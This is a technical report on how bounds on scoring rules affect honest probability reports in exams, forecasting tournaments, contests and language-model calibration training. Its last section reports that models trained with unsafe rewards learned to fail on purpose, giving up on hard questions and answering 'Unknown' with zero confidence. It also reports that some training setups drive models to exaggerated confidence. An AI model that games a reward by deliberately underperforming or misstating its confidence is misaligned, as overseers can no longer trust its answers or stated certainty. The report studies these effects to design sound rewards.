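The corrected score's average provably equals the average the forecaster would have received with perfect records. A scorer can therefore compare results from archives with different error rates, which mixing does not allow. The correction adds variance, which grows with the square of the gap between a report's scores for failure and for no failure. For a report of 0.1% on a server that stays up, the corrected score has a standard deviation of 0.15 under the Brier rule and 1.0 under the log rule. The log version also gives infinite credit for a report of 0% whenever the record shows no failure. The Brier score is the safer choice here, and *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that forecast whether research findings would replicate, used it with this correction.

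Weather researchers face the same problem with imperfect instruments. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, average the ordinary score over the possible true outcomes, weighted by their probability given the record. They prove that the resulting score has no more variance than an earlier correction of the kind Liu and Chen use. But the scorer needs to know how often the event happens. If the scorer assumes that servers fail on 0.1% of mornings, a recorded failure has a 4.7% chance of being real. An engineer with good reason to believe 10% on a particular morning would then get the best expected score by reporting 0.5%. The method suits a scorer with a reliable model of the truth, which few people who run forecasting tournaments have.

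All of these corrections depend on a good estimate of the error rate. If a scorer who uses mixing or Liu and Chen's formula assumes 2% and the true rate is 0.5%, engineers with beliefs below about 1.5% do best by reporting 0%. The two wrong answers that Bosse and colleagues found in 100 questions are consistent with a rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,100 checks, or 680 hours at their average of 13 minutes each. Modelling the noise is worth that effort for a large archive with a stable error rate. If the scorer has only a rough guess at the rate, clipping is safer, because setting ε too high gives extreme reports the same score instead of rewarding false certainty.

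### Auditing the surprises

Checking records by hand takes much less time if the scorer checks only the surprising ones. Over 1,000 mornings with a 0.1% chance of failure, a system with 2% noise records about 21 failures, 20 of them false. Rechecking those 21 would take about four and a half hours, compared with 217 hours for all 1,000. Rechecking also lets the scorer distinguish between very small probabilities again, which is impossible with a clip at 2%. For a benchmark with few surprises and records that people can verify, rechecking the surprising records is better than clipping.

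The scorer should not choose which records to check based on the forecaster's own report. Suppose the scorer rechecks an outcome only if the engineer gave it a probability below 5%. If she believes the probability is 7%, she can report just under 5% to make sure the scorer catches any false alarm. Her expected log loss is then 0.253, compared with 0.296 for the best report that doesn't trigger a check.

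The scorer can use other people's forecasts, or disagreement between resolvers, to decide which resolutions to check. Three of Bosse and colleagues' agents did not all agree on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and checking only those would take about 28 hours instead of 325. But the agents sometimes make the same mistake. If they all miss an obscure event that nobody expected, neither method will catch the error, so the scorer should also check a random sample.

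*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* discards any generated question that its resolver could not settle or answered differently from the source article. This removed 2,095 of 4,763 questions. Discarding questions takes less work than checking them manually, but it can leave a benchmark with too many easily verified events.

### Reporting two scores

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Reporting all three requires no estimate of the noise. In the example of the two engineers, the vaguer one gets the better log score, but the accurate one gets the better Brier score. A reader who sees that the scores disagree has reason to check the most confident forecasts.

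The Brier score alone would fail to show much of a forecaster's skill on rare events. The same paper imagines 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but reports the base rate on the other questions has an average Brier loss of 0.125. A second forecaster, who reports the base rate on the rare events but cuts the Brier loss on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, has a lower average of 0.099. If the second forecaster is calibrated and equally confident on each of the 50% questions, the average log losses are much closer, at 0.347 and 0.338 respectively.

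Two scores can still share the same error. On the rare failures alone, wrong records give the vaguer engineer better log and Brier scores. A calibration chart would show failures on 2.1% of the mornings when the accurate engineer said 0.1%, making her look overconfident. Reporting both scores works well for published comparisons, where readers can weigh a disagreement between them. A prize or a training reward must be based on one number, so its designer still has to choose between clipping, modelling the noise and checking the records.

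## How have exams, tournaments and benchmarks bounded their scores?

Organizers of exams, forecasting platforms and machine-learning contests have used most of the bounds described so far, often without stating which one. Some also award prizes in ways that encourage reporting extreme probabilities even when the score doesn't.

### Exams

In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a truncated log score for multiple-choice tests on which students give a probability for each answer. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, describe the version used at RAND, an American research organization. If a question has k possible answers and the student gives the correct one a probability of r, the score is

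0.5K × log₁₀(k × r), with r at least 0.01,

where K sets the range of the scale. With K at 100 and two possible answers, being certain and right earns 15 points, being certain and wrong costs 85, and an even split earns nothing. Shuford and Brown accept that the limit sacrifices some accuracy for very small probabilities, and suggest a much lower limit for tests where those matter.

In *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests*, Rippey (1986) used the same formula at a medical center in Connecticut, adding 76 points so that scores on three-answer questions ran from about 0 to 100. Rippey cites the 1966 paper to show that honesty is optimal only between 2.7% and 97.3%, but calls the deviation negligible.

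The 1966 rule appears to have been a floor on the score, because the figure of 2.7% matches the point in section 3 where a floor at 1% stops rewarding reports of zero. Its designers seem to have known where it stopped being proper.

Rippey was right to call the effect negligible in his own program, because students could only assign probabilities in steps of 10%. On a two-answer question, a student choosing between reporting 0% and 10% for an answer does better with 0% if she thinks its probability is below 4.4% under the floor, or below 4.0% under report clipping. Without a bound, a student with any doubt would have to report 10%, so such coarse steps needed some kind of bound to be usable.

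Shuford and Brown measured overconfidence on these tests by comparing the information that people's probabilities implied with the information their results supported. On a first test, most of 66 people overestimated what they knew. Of the 11 people who later took many tests, none underestimated their knowledge, and the most overconfident gave probabilities that implied 2.44 times as much information as she had. Two girls aged 9 and 12 were more realistic than three of the five people with doctorates. But the measure covers the whole range of probabilities, so it can't show whether the floor led anyone to report zero.

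Other teachers have left the log score unbounded. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, tells students on the first day that a score of minus infinity on the midterm or any quiz means dropping the class or failing it. Students can protect themselves with a "safe harbor statement", which replaces any zero they write with a small probability of their choice, such as 0.1%. The scorer then rescales the answers to sum to 1. This does not weaken the incentive to be honest, because a student who writes 0 is in effect reporting her chosen probability, which she could have written herself. The statement changes only zeros, so a student who writes one in a million can still lose heavily if that answer is correct.

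The 61,800 probabilities that Bickel's 1,030 Stanford students gave (section 4) were well calibrated over most of the range. But almost 40% of them were between 0 and 5%, and the analysis treats all of these as 2.5%, so it can't show whether students who wrote 0.1% knew more than students who wrote 4%.

### Metaculus

The public forecasting platform Metaculus requires predictions on yes-or-no questions to be between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Its Baseline score is a rescaled log score that gives 0 for a prediction of 50% and 100 for a perfect one, so these limits keep it between −897 and 99.9. A forecaster who believes 0.01% does best by entering 0.1%, so readers should take an entry of 0.1% to mean "0.1% or less". Limiting entries avoids the ties that clipping after submission would create, since forecasters can't enter the other reports that would get the same score.

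The Peer score, which Metaculus uses to rank people in tournaments, is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Her forecast doesn't affect the other forecasters' scores, so subtracting them doesn't change her best report.

For a question with a numerical answer, the forecaster gives a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the answer falls there. If the permitted range is rescaled to a width of 1, a completely uninformative forecast has a height of 1 everywhere. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to the forecaster's curve to prevent extreme scores, then takes the logarithm of the curve's height at the true answer. Its FAQ calls this scoring rule proper.

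That depends on what counts as the forecast. If the forecaster believes a density p(x) and Metaculus adds the layer to whatever she submits, the smoothing formula from section 3 makes her best submission

1.01 × p(x) − 0.01.

Where her belief has a height of 10, she should submit 10.09, and where it has a height of 0.5, she should submit 0.495. Where it is below about 0.0099, she should submit zero, so her submission no longer shows how unlikely she thinks those answers are. An honest submission is therefore not quite optimal. Above that cutoff, adding the layer to her adjusted curve gives 1.01 times her belief, so if readers see the curve with the layer included, they can recover her honest forecast by dividing by 1.01.

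A forecaster can undo the layer this way only if she controls the exact shape of the curve, so one who must choose among preset shapes may not be able to. But ignoring the layer lowers her score by at most ln 1.01 on average, or about half a point on the Baseline scale, where the average score on these questions is 13.

For questions with a short list of numerical answers, the FAQ describes a minimum probability of 0.01 divided by the number of possible answers, and calls this "effectively the same operation" as adding a layer. But if the minimum applies to what forecasters can submit, someone whose probabilities are all above it should submit them unchanged, whereas an added layer gives her a reason to adjust nearly all of them.

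Metaculus also uses the term "score truncation", but for how it scores questions that resolve early rather than for a bound on scores. For example, a question about whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Metaculus averages scores over time and counts the period between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. Without those zeros, early days would count for more whenever the event happened, and forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their predictions later.

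Until November 2023 the main score was Metaculus points, which combined a log score with simulated bets against other players. In the simplest bet, a player who predicts more than the community's probability c gains 1 − c if the event happens and loses c if it doesn't. A user with a decision threshold of c faces the same choice, so the bet puts all its threshold weight on c. Metaculus acknowledged on its help page that the betting functions were "largely flat", but called them proper because no other prediction could beat the true probability. In this report's terms, they were weakly proper. If everyone else predicted between 2% and 50%, the bets gave a player the same score for 0.1% as for 1.9%, so only the log score distinguished the two predictions.

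Complaints about Metaculus's points focused on how they rewarded participation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that on many questions a player could gain points even by being as wrong as possible. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the rule was proper, but objected that it rewarded people for guessing quickly on a thousand questions instead of researching one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that a slightly generous score encouraged more predictions, which made the platform more useful. The fact that the rule is proper doesn't settle this dispute, because a bonus for taking part doesn't change which prediction is best. Peer scores, which always add up to zero on a question, no longer let everyone gain points.

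### Software and contests

Competitors' software often sets the bound. scikit-learn used to clip reported probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵ by default and let users choose a different limit. It later tied the default to numerical precision. It deprecated the user-chosen limit in version 1.3, and its current documentation gives only the automatic one. The R package mlr3measures clips at 10⁻¹⁵ unless the user changes the limit.

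scikit-learn's developers disagreed about whether to clip at all. In the discussion of a code change by jeremiedbb (2024), in *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5*, one of them argued for no clipping, asking "who are we to judge and MODIFY uncalibrated predicted probabilities!" Another preferred to return an infinite loss, but worried that other parts of the library might need a finite one. They kept the existing behavior. A participant also suggested clipping only the probability of the outcome that occurred, so that a perfect forecast would get a loss of exactly zero. This would have replaced report clipping with an improper floor on the score, although at scikit-learn's precision the floor would have affected only beliefs below about one in a quadrillion.

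Contest organizers have also limited the worst possible score by clipping probabilities. Analytics Vidhya's *Using Platt Scaling and Isotonic Regression to Minimize LogLoss Error in R* (2016) reproduces log loss code from the forum of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The code clips probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵, so the worst loss is 34.5. In the thread *0's and Logarithmic Loss Metric*, a staff member at DrivenData, another contest site, said that its code also clips probabilities so that "no poor person scores infinity". Someone in the same thread shared a function that clips at 10⁻⁵, which makes the worst loss 11.5. A competitor who tested a model with that function before entering a contest with the Kaggle rule would have underestimated the maximum penalty for a confident mistake by a factor of three.

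Contestants also clip their own forecasts, usually because their models are overconfident. In the forum thread *Kaggle evaluation*, a contestant reported a loss of 0.160 after clipping predictions at 0.1%, 0.116 at 1% and 0.120 at 5%, and asked why the middle value was best. A model that was nearly certain of every prediction and wrong 2.3% of the time would get close to all three results. Clipping such a model's predictions at its error rate would minimize its loss, at about 0.110. Clipping to correct overconfidence would help even if every outcome were recorded correctly.

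### Benchmarks for AI forecasters

The main benchmarks for AI forecasters treat certainty differently. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which can accept reports of 0 and 1 without clipping. FutureX grades AI agents' answers to questions about future events, so it doesn't reward honest probabilities. Metaculus scores its AI bot tournaments with Peer scores, which depend on the log score and its limits on extreme reports.

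A developer could reach different conclusions about the same overconfident model depending on whether they use the Peer score or the Brier score. If a bot believes an event has a 2% chance but reports 0.1%, it loses about 4.1 Peer points on average compared with an honest report, while its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0004. Good results on a Brier benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model's smallest probabilities are accurate.

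### Prizes for rank

Even a strictly proper score can lead to extreme reports if only the highest scorers win a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, her expected score falls, but she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

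Shuford and Brown had warned about this in 1974. They pointed out that if there is a prize for a perfect score, a student should put 100% on one answer to every question, however unsure she is. A pass mark can instead lead her to report less confidence than she has. In their example, a student thinks she has an 80% chance of being right on each of 20 two-answer questions. Putting 100% on the right answer earns 1 point, an even split earns nothing, and she needs 0.58 points in total to pass. She has an 8.7% chance of failing if she reports 80% each time, but only a 1.0% chance if she reports 60%. If she has to report the same probability for every question, the best one depends only on the pass mark, not on what she believes.

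Kaggle's annual contest to predict the American college basketball tournament shows that people act on these incentives. Entrants give a probability for each of 2,278 possible pairings and are scored on the 63 games played after the preliminary round, according to *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modelled both the games and his rivals' likely forecasts, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that this raised his chance of a top-five finish from 15% to 25%. Each entrant could submit two sets of forecasts, which makes gambling safer because an entrant can report 100% for a team in one set and 0% in the other, so that one of them is sure to gain.

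A bound on losses makes these gambles less risky. Suppose an entrant believes a favorite has an 80% chance of winning but reports the highest probability allowed. The table shows what she gains if the favorite wins, what she loses if it doesn't, and roughly how many successful gambles would make up for one failure.

| Rule | Gain if right | Extra loss if wrong | Successes to repay a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
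| Log, report clipped at 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.223 | 32.9 | 148 |
| Log, reports limited to 0.1%–99.9% | 0.222 | 5.30 | 24 |
| Log, score floored at 1% | 0.223 | 3.00 | 13 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.36 | 9 |

Favorites like this win 80% of the time, so gambling lowers her average score under all four rules. But with only 63 games, one failed gamble ruins her entry under the first rule, while she could still recover under the Brier score. The bound matters less if there is only one question or if any failure puts the prize out of reach, because a forecaster who has lost the prize doesn't care about the margin.

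Kaggle has moved its NCAA basketball contest from log loss, the first rule in the table, to the Brier score, the last. Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced an earlier edition with log loss and $100,000 in prizes, and *Kaggle Competition*, a guide to the 2026 contest, gives the Brier score as the metric. The change removed infinite losses but made it easier to survive a failed gamble. One entrant's account, *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023*, describes manually overriding some predictions to make them more extreme "for better log-loss score", then reports the result as a Brier score of 0.188. A few entrants' accounts can't show whether gambling became more common after the change.

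### Sharing out the prize money

Dividing a prize among many forecasters can still reward distorted probabilities. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities to reach the top few places. Until March 2024, Metaculus scored each forecaster by comparing her log score with that of the median forecast. Her share of the money was proportional to the exponential of her total score, multiplied by the fraction of the time she had a forecast in place.

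The exponential undoes the logarithm, so if the score uses natural logarithms and the median forecast is m, a report of q multiplies her share by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The average of these is a straight line in q, like the absolute error in section 1, so as long as her share of the pool is small, she maximizes her expected winnings by reporting the highest allowed probability when her belief is above the median and the lowest when it is below. With a belief of 60% and a median of 50%, an honest report multiplies her share by 1.04 on average, while a report of 99.9% multiplies it by 1.20. The extreme report also reduces her share to almost nothing 40% of the time, which would deter many people but not a program that maximizes its average winnings.

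The current rule makes each share proportional to the square of the forecaster's total Peer score, and pays nothing if the total is negative. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The average of a squared total is the square of its average plus its variance, so a forecaster can gain by making her total more variable. If the size of the pool's other claims is fixed and her total is very unlikely to be negative, her best report is

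q = p + p(1 − p) × D/M,

where M is her expected total Peer score divided by 100. D is the gap between her report and the other forecasters' average, measured in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and everyone else reports 60%. She should report about 84% if she expects a total of 500 points, and about 80.7% if she expects 2,500. The distortion shrinks as her expected total grows, which supports Metaculus's claim for long tournaments and successful forecasters. The distortion moves her report away from the crowd's, which sometimes makes it less certain. If she believed 60% and the others reported 80%, she should report 54% with an expected total of 500. Someone who expects to finish near zero has a stronger reason to gamble, because the rule pays nothing for a negative total, however bad it is.

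Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without randomness can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters has a chance of winning equal to 1/n plus 1/n times the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. The chances sum to 1, and honesty maximizes each forecaster's chance if the score is strictly proper. The score must also lie between 0 and 1 so that nobody's chance can be negative, which rules out the unbounded log score but allows 1 minus the Brier loss.

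In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning the lottery if both are honest, and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Exaggerating no longer helps her, but on a single question the more accurate forecaster is only slightly more likely to win. For competitions with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

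These lotteries do little to encourage accuracy on rare events. Under the Brier score, rounding a 0.1% belief down to zero lowers a forecaster's chance of winning a two-person lottery by only one in two million. Competition organizers may accept that to remove the incentive to gamble. Witkowski and colleagues also cite some evidence that exaggeration can be useful, a 2013 model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They note, however, that better ways of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

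## What do bounded rewards teach language models to report?

Bounded rewards have taught language models to state confidence that roughly matches how often they are right. There is much less evidence about reports near 0% and 100%, where the bound takes effect. How much the calibration score counts relative to the reward for correct answers, and how the training algorithm rescales the rewards, have had larger measured effects than the bound.

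### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning (section 1), the score of a model's answer or forecast becomes its reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The algorithm calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting a baseline from its reward. The baseline is often the average reward of several responses to the same question.

If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose the model that reads server logs samples four reports for one morning, and the scorer uses the log score with ε at 1%. The table gives the advantage of each report.

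| Report | Server fails, either bound | Server stays up, report clipped | Server stays up, score floored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.275 | +0.0051 | +0.0106 |
| 0.5% | −0.275 | +0.0051 | +0.0066 |
| 1% | −0.275 | +0.0051 | +0.0016 |
| 3% | +0.824 | −0.0153 | −0.0188 |

Report clipping gives the three lowest reports the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between them. A floor on the score instead favors the lowest report on quiet mornings, as it did for gradients in section 3.

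### Training the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trained models with a clipped log reward. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered trivia questions and gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The model wrote its answer first, and training adjusted only the confidence, so the reward could not change the answers and accuracy stayed at 63%.

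Before training, the model mostly gave confidences of 8 or above. Training reduced its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence, from 0.346 to 0.023. The model's confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, up from 59%, with ties counting as half.

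The improvement was less complete for other models and question sets. The same method reduced the error from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B. The Llama model trained on trivia also improved on medical exam questions, from 0.448 to 0.115, but not on commonsense questions, where the error was 0.282 before and 0.293 after. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activations had a slightly lower calibration error on the trivia questions but transferred less well to the other two sets.

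The paper describes its bound in two ways that do not match. The main text clips the confidence p to between ε and 1 − ε, with ε at 0.001. For wrong answers, however, the appendices print

log(min(1 − p, 1 − ε)).

When p is 1, the smaller of the two numbers is 0, so a wrong answer at full confidence still receives an infinite penalty. As printed, the formula clips only confidence near zero. It is probably a misprint, because the training rescaled rewards to run from −1 to 1, which is impossible with an infinite penalty. The obvious correction is log(max(1 − p, ε)). Combined with the printed formula for right answers, log(max(p, ε)), it would produce a floor on the score instead of the clipping that the main text describes, and a score with that floor is not proper.

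Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that clipping has a minor effect when ε is small enough, but they don't test this. Their argument also doesn't cover how ε changes the meaning of "10 out of 10" on an eleven-point scale. There, ε affects only the reports 0 and 10, and it determines how sure the model should be before it moves from 9 to 10. With ε at 0.001, a 10 counts as 99.9%, and it has a higher expected score than a 9 when the model's chance of being right is above 97.8%. The switch comes at 96.0% with ε at 0.01, and at 99.1% with ε at one in a million. Rounding to the nearest step would put it at 95%.

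### When a wrong answer pays

Developers usually want training to improve the answers as well as the confidence. The log score cannot do this alone, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained both the answer and the confidence of Qwen 2.5 3B on the log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Training on the Brier score alone had the same result.

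The usual remedy is to add 1 point for a correct answer, but with the log score this can still reward failure (section 1). An honest model with a chance p of being right expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and this honest total is negative until p reaches about 64.8%. Below that point, failing on purpose, which earns zero, pays better. The table compares this reward with two that use the Brier loss.

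| Chance of being right | 1 point + log score | 1 point − Brier loss | 1 point − twice the Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.27 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.07 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

With one Brier loss, the honest total simplifies to p², which is never negative and always rises with p. Damani and colleagues use this reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They prove that the best confidence to report for any answer is the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that when each answer is reported with that confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

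The theorem extends to other bounded proper scores if the reward for correctness is large enough. At every confidence level, the reward must be greater than the loss after a right answer minus the loss after a wrong one. This difference has a maximum of 1 for the Brier score, at zero confidence, but has no upper limit for the log score.

### How much the log score can count

Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards are safe, by which they mean rewards that meet three requirements. First, the reward f(c) for a right answer should rise with the reported confidence c, while the reward g(c) for a wrong answer should fall. Second, reporting its honest confidence should maximize the model's expected reward. Third, a better chance of being right should never lower the expected reward. The third requirement matters because a model can always reduce its chance of being right by answering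 some questions with gibberish.

For smooth rewards, a weak version of these requirements holds if and only if three conditions do:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, h(c);
- h(c) is never positive;
- as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If h(c) is always negative, the strict version holds too. The first two conditions restate the threshold picture from section 2, because −h(c) is the threshold weight. The third prevents deliberate failure. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This rate grows with p, so if it is nonnegative at p = 0, it is nonnegative everywhere.

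The reward therefore needs a bound only at the low-confidence end. One of the paper's rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is strictly safe, although the penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence is infinite. A designer who worries mainly about overconfidence could keep the log score's unbounded penalty for confident wrong answers without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly.

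The same reasoning gives a limit for report clipping. Let k be the weight on the log score, so that a right answer earns 1 + k ln c. With confidence clipped at ε, the third condition becomes 1 + k ln ε ≥ k ln(1 − ε), or

k ≤ 1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε).

Clipping puts a corner in the reward, so the theorem for smooth rewards does not strictly apply, but the slope of the total reward under honest reporting gives the same limit on k. That limit is about 0.22 when ε is 1%, 0.14 when ε is 0.1%, and 0.07 when ε is one in a million. Giving the log score its full weight (k = 1) would require clipping at about 27%. Clipping at 1% with k = 1 hardly helps, because the model still earns more by failing whenever its chance of success is below about 64.2%.

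Lowering the weight also removes much of the log score's advantage for small probabilities. With a clip at 1% and k at 0.22, the penalty for rounding a 2% belief to zero is only about twice the Brier score's, instead of ten times.

### What the models did

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples to make some questions hard to answer. They trained a comparison model with a reward for correctness alone.

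| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time, and its figures are what it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Its reward did not depend on the stated confidence, so nothing in training discouraged this. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training and 0.40 for the untrained model. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

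Tan and colleagues then compared safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the harder questions from two mathematics collections, BigMath and DeepMath, and on easy and hard questions from a dataset with missing paragraphs like the one above.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Missing paragraphs, easy | Missing paragraphs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
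| Correctness + log, k = 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log, k = 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Correctness − Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Among questions with missing paragraphs, doubling the Brier loss cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy ones and by more than half on the hard ones. As the theory predicts, the model had learned to stop attempting questions where it was least likely to succeed, and some of its responses became "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

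The theory predicts the size of this effect less well. On BigMath, it predicts that a model with about a one-in-three chance of solving a hard problem will stop trying under either unsafe reward, but accuracy barely fell under one of the two. On DeepMath, the model stopped solving even the easy problems, though it could solve more than half of them after training on correctness alone. It may have stopped trying early in training, when its chance of success was lower. A developer who saw only the BigMath results could easily miss the problem.

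The weight of 0.19 in the table is 1/ln 202. It works because the experiments limited how low a confidence could count. The model reported a whole percentage c from 0 to 100, and the scorer converted it to (c + 0.5)/101, so a report of 0% counted as 1/202, or about 0.495%. This is smoothing by mixing, with a uniform share of 1/101. It moves the best report by less than half a percentage point, so rounding to whole percentages hides most of the distortion.

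Models trained with different proper rewards can also learn to report different levels of confidence. Tan and colleagues built a family of strictly proper rewards that differ only in how they distribute weight across thresholds. Some put more weight on low thresholds, which penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. Honest confidence is optimal under all of them, but models trained with those rewards generally ended up more overconfident than models trained with the others. The most extreme of those rewards left Qwen 2.5 3B only slightly less overconfident on BigMath than correctness-only training did. If a reward penalizes a mistake weakly, training can stop before it corrects the mistake. Clipping and bounded scores both weaken the penalty for false certainty.

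Safe rewards can have other drawbacks. The reward with an infinite penalty for confident mistakes produced good calibration on BigMath, but accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems was 29.2%, compared with 41.9% for correctness-only training. The experiment does not show whether the penalty caused the lower accuracy.

### Dividing by the spread

Even a strictly proper reward can teach a model to exaggerate its confidence if the training algorithm rescales the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, samples a group of responses to one question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that this division makes models extremely overconfident when they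 forecast uncertain events.

Dividing rewards by their spread distorts the reports a model learns to give when a whole group of reports is scored against one outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model's reports, q, cluster around 60%. Under the log score, a small change in q changes the score more when the event doesn't happen, because 1 − q is smaller than q. The rewards are therefore more spread out in that case, so the division shrinks them more, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

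In large groups, according to the approximation that Bereket and Leskovec derive, training behaves as if the chance of each outcome had been divided by the spread of the scores under that outcome. If the reports cluster tightly around r and the true chance is p, the size of the shift is easy to work out. Under any smooth proper rule with a positive threshold weight w, the score changes at a rate of (1 − r)w(r) when the event happens and r × w(r) when it doesn't. The weight cancels, and the model is pushed towards a report with odds of

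p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r).

If an event has a 60% chance and the model reports it honestly, the reported odds are 1.5 and the target odds are 2.25, or 69%. Once the reports reach 69%, the target rises to 77%, and then to 84%. For a true chance of 2%, the first target is 0.04%. The target matches an honest report only when the true chance is 50%. Because the weight cancels, replacing the log score with the Brier score or another smooth bounded rule does not help.

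Bereket and Leskovec tested this on simulated questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and allowed reports from 1% to 99%. Standard GRPO drove the reports to 1% for categories below 50% and to 99% for categories above it. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

| Training algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
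|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO, two other training algorithms, do not divide by the group's spread. Accuracy hardly differs because it depends only on which side of 50% a report falls.

The clipping in PPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a response and does not change the score. Bereket and Leskovec found that it did not bias the reported probabilities, even when they made the limit very tight.

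### Forecasting real events

*AlphaBet* combines these choices in a model that searches the news before it forecasts. The paper trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved Polymarket questions, with several forecast dates for each, and used the Brier loss as the reward. On 230 later questions, the model's Brier loss, summed over outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The outcome it rated most likely happened on 50.5% of these questions, up from 41.6% before training. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

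Most of the measured gain came from stating better probabilities. To separate this from better searching, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models. The articles found after training lowered the loss by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model had a loss about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's.

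Another experiment compared the Brier reward with a log reward floored at 0.001, each with and without GRPO's division. The table shows the results after 39 training steps. The log scores use the same floor.

| Reward | Divided by spread? | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log, floored at 0.001 | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Log, floored at 0.001 | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |

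The division did far more damage than the choice of reward. It made the forecasts too extreme without significantly changing how often the favorite outcome happened. For one of the four models, trained on the Brier reward with division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were also unusable and received the worst possible score. But the damage was still clear when the researchers compared only forecasts that were usable both with and without division. *AlphaBet* also proves that with more than two outcomes, division can flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes instead of sharpening it.

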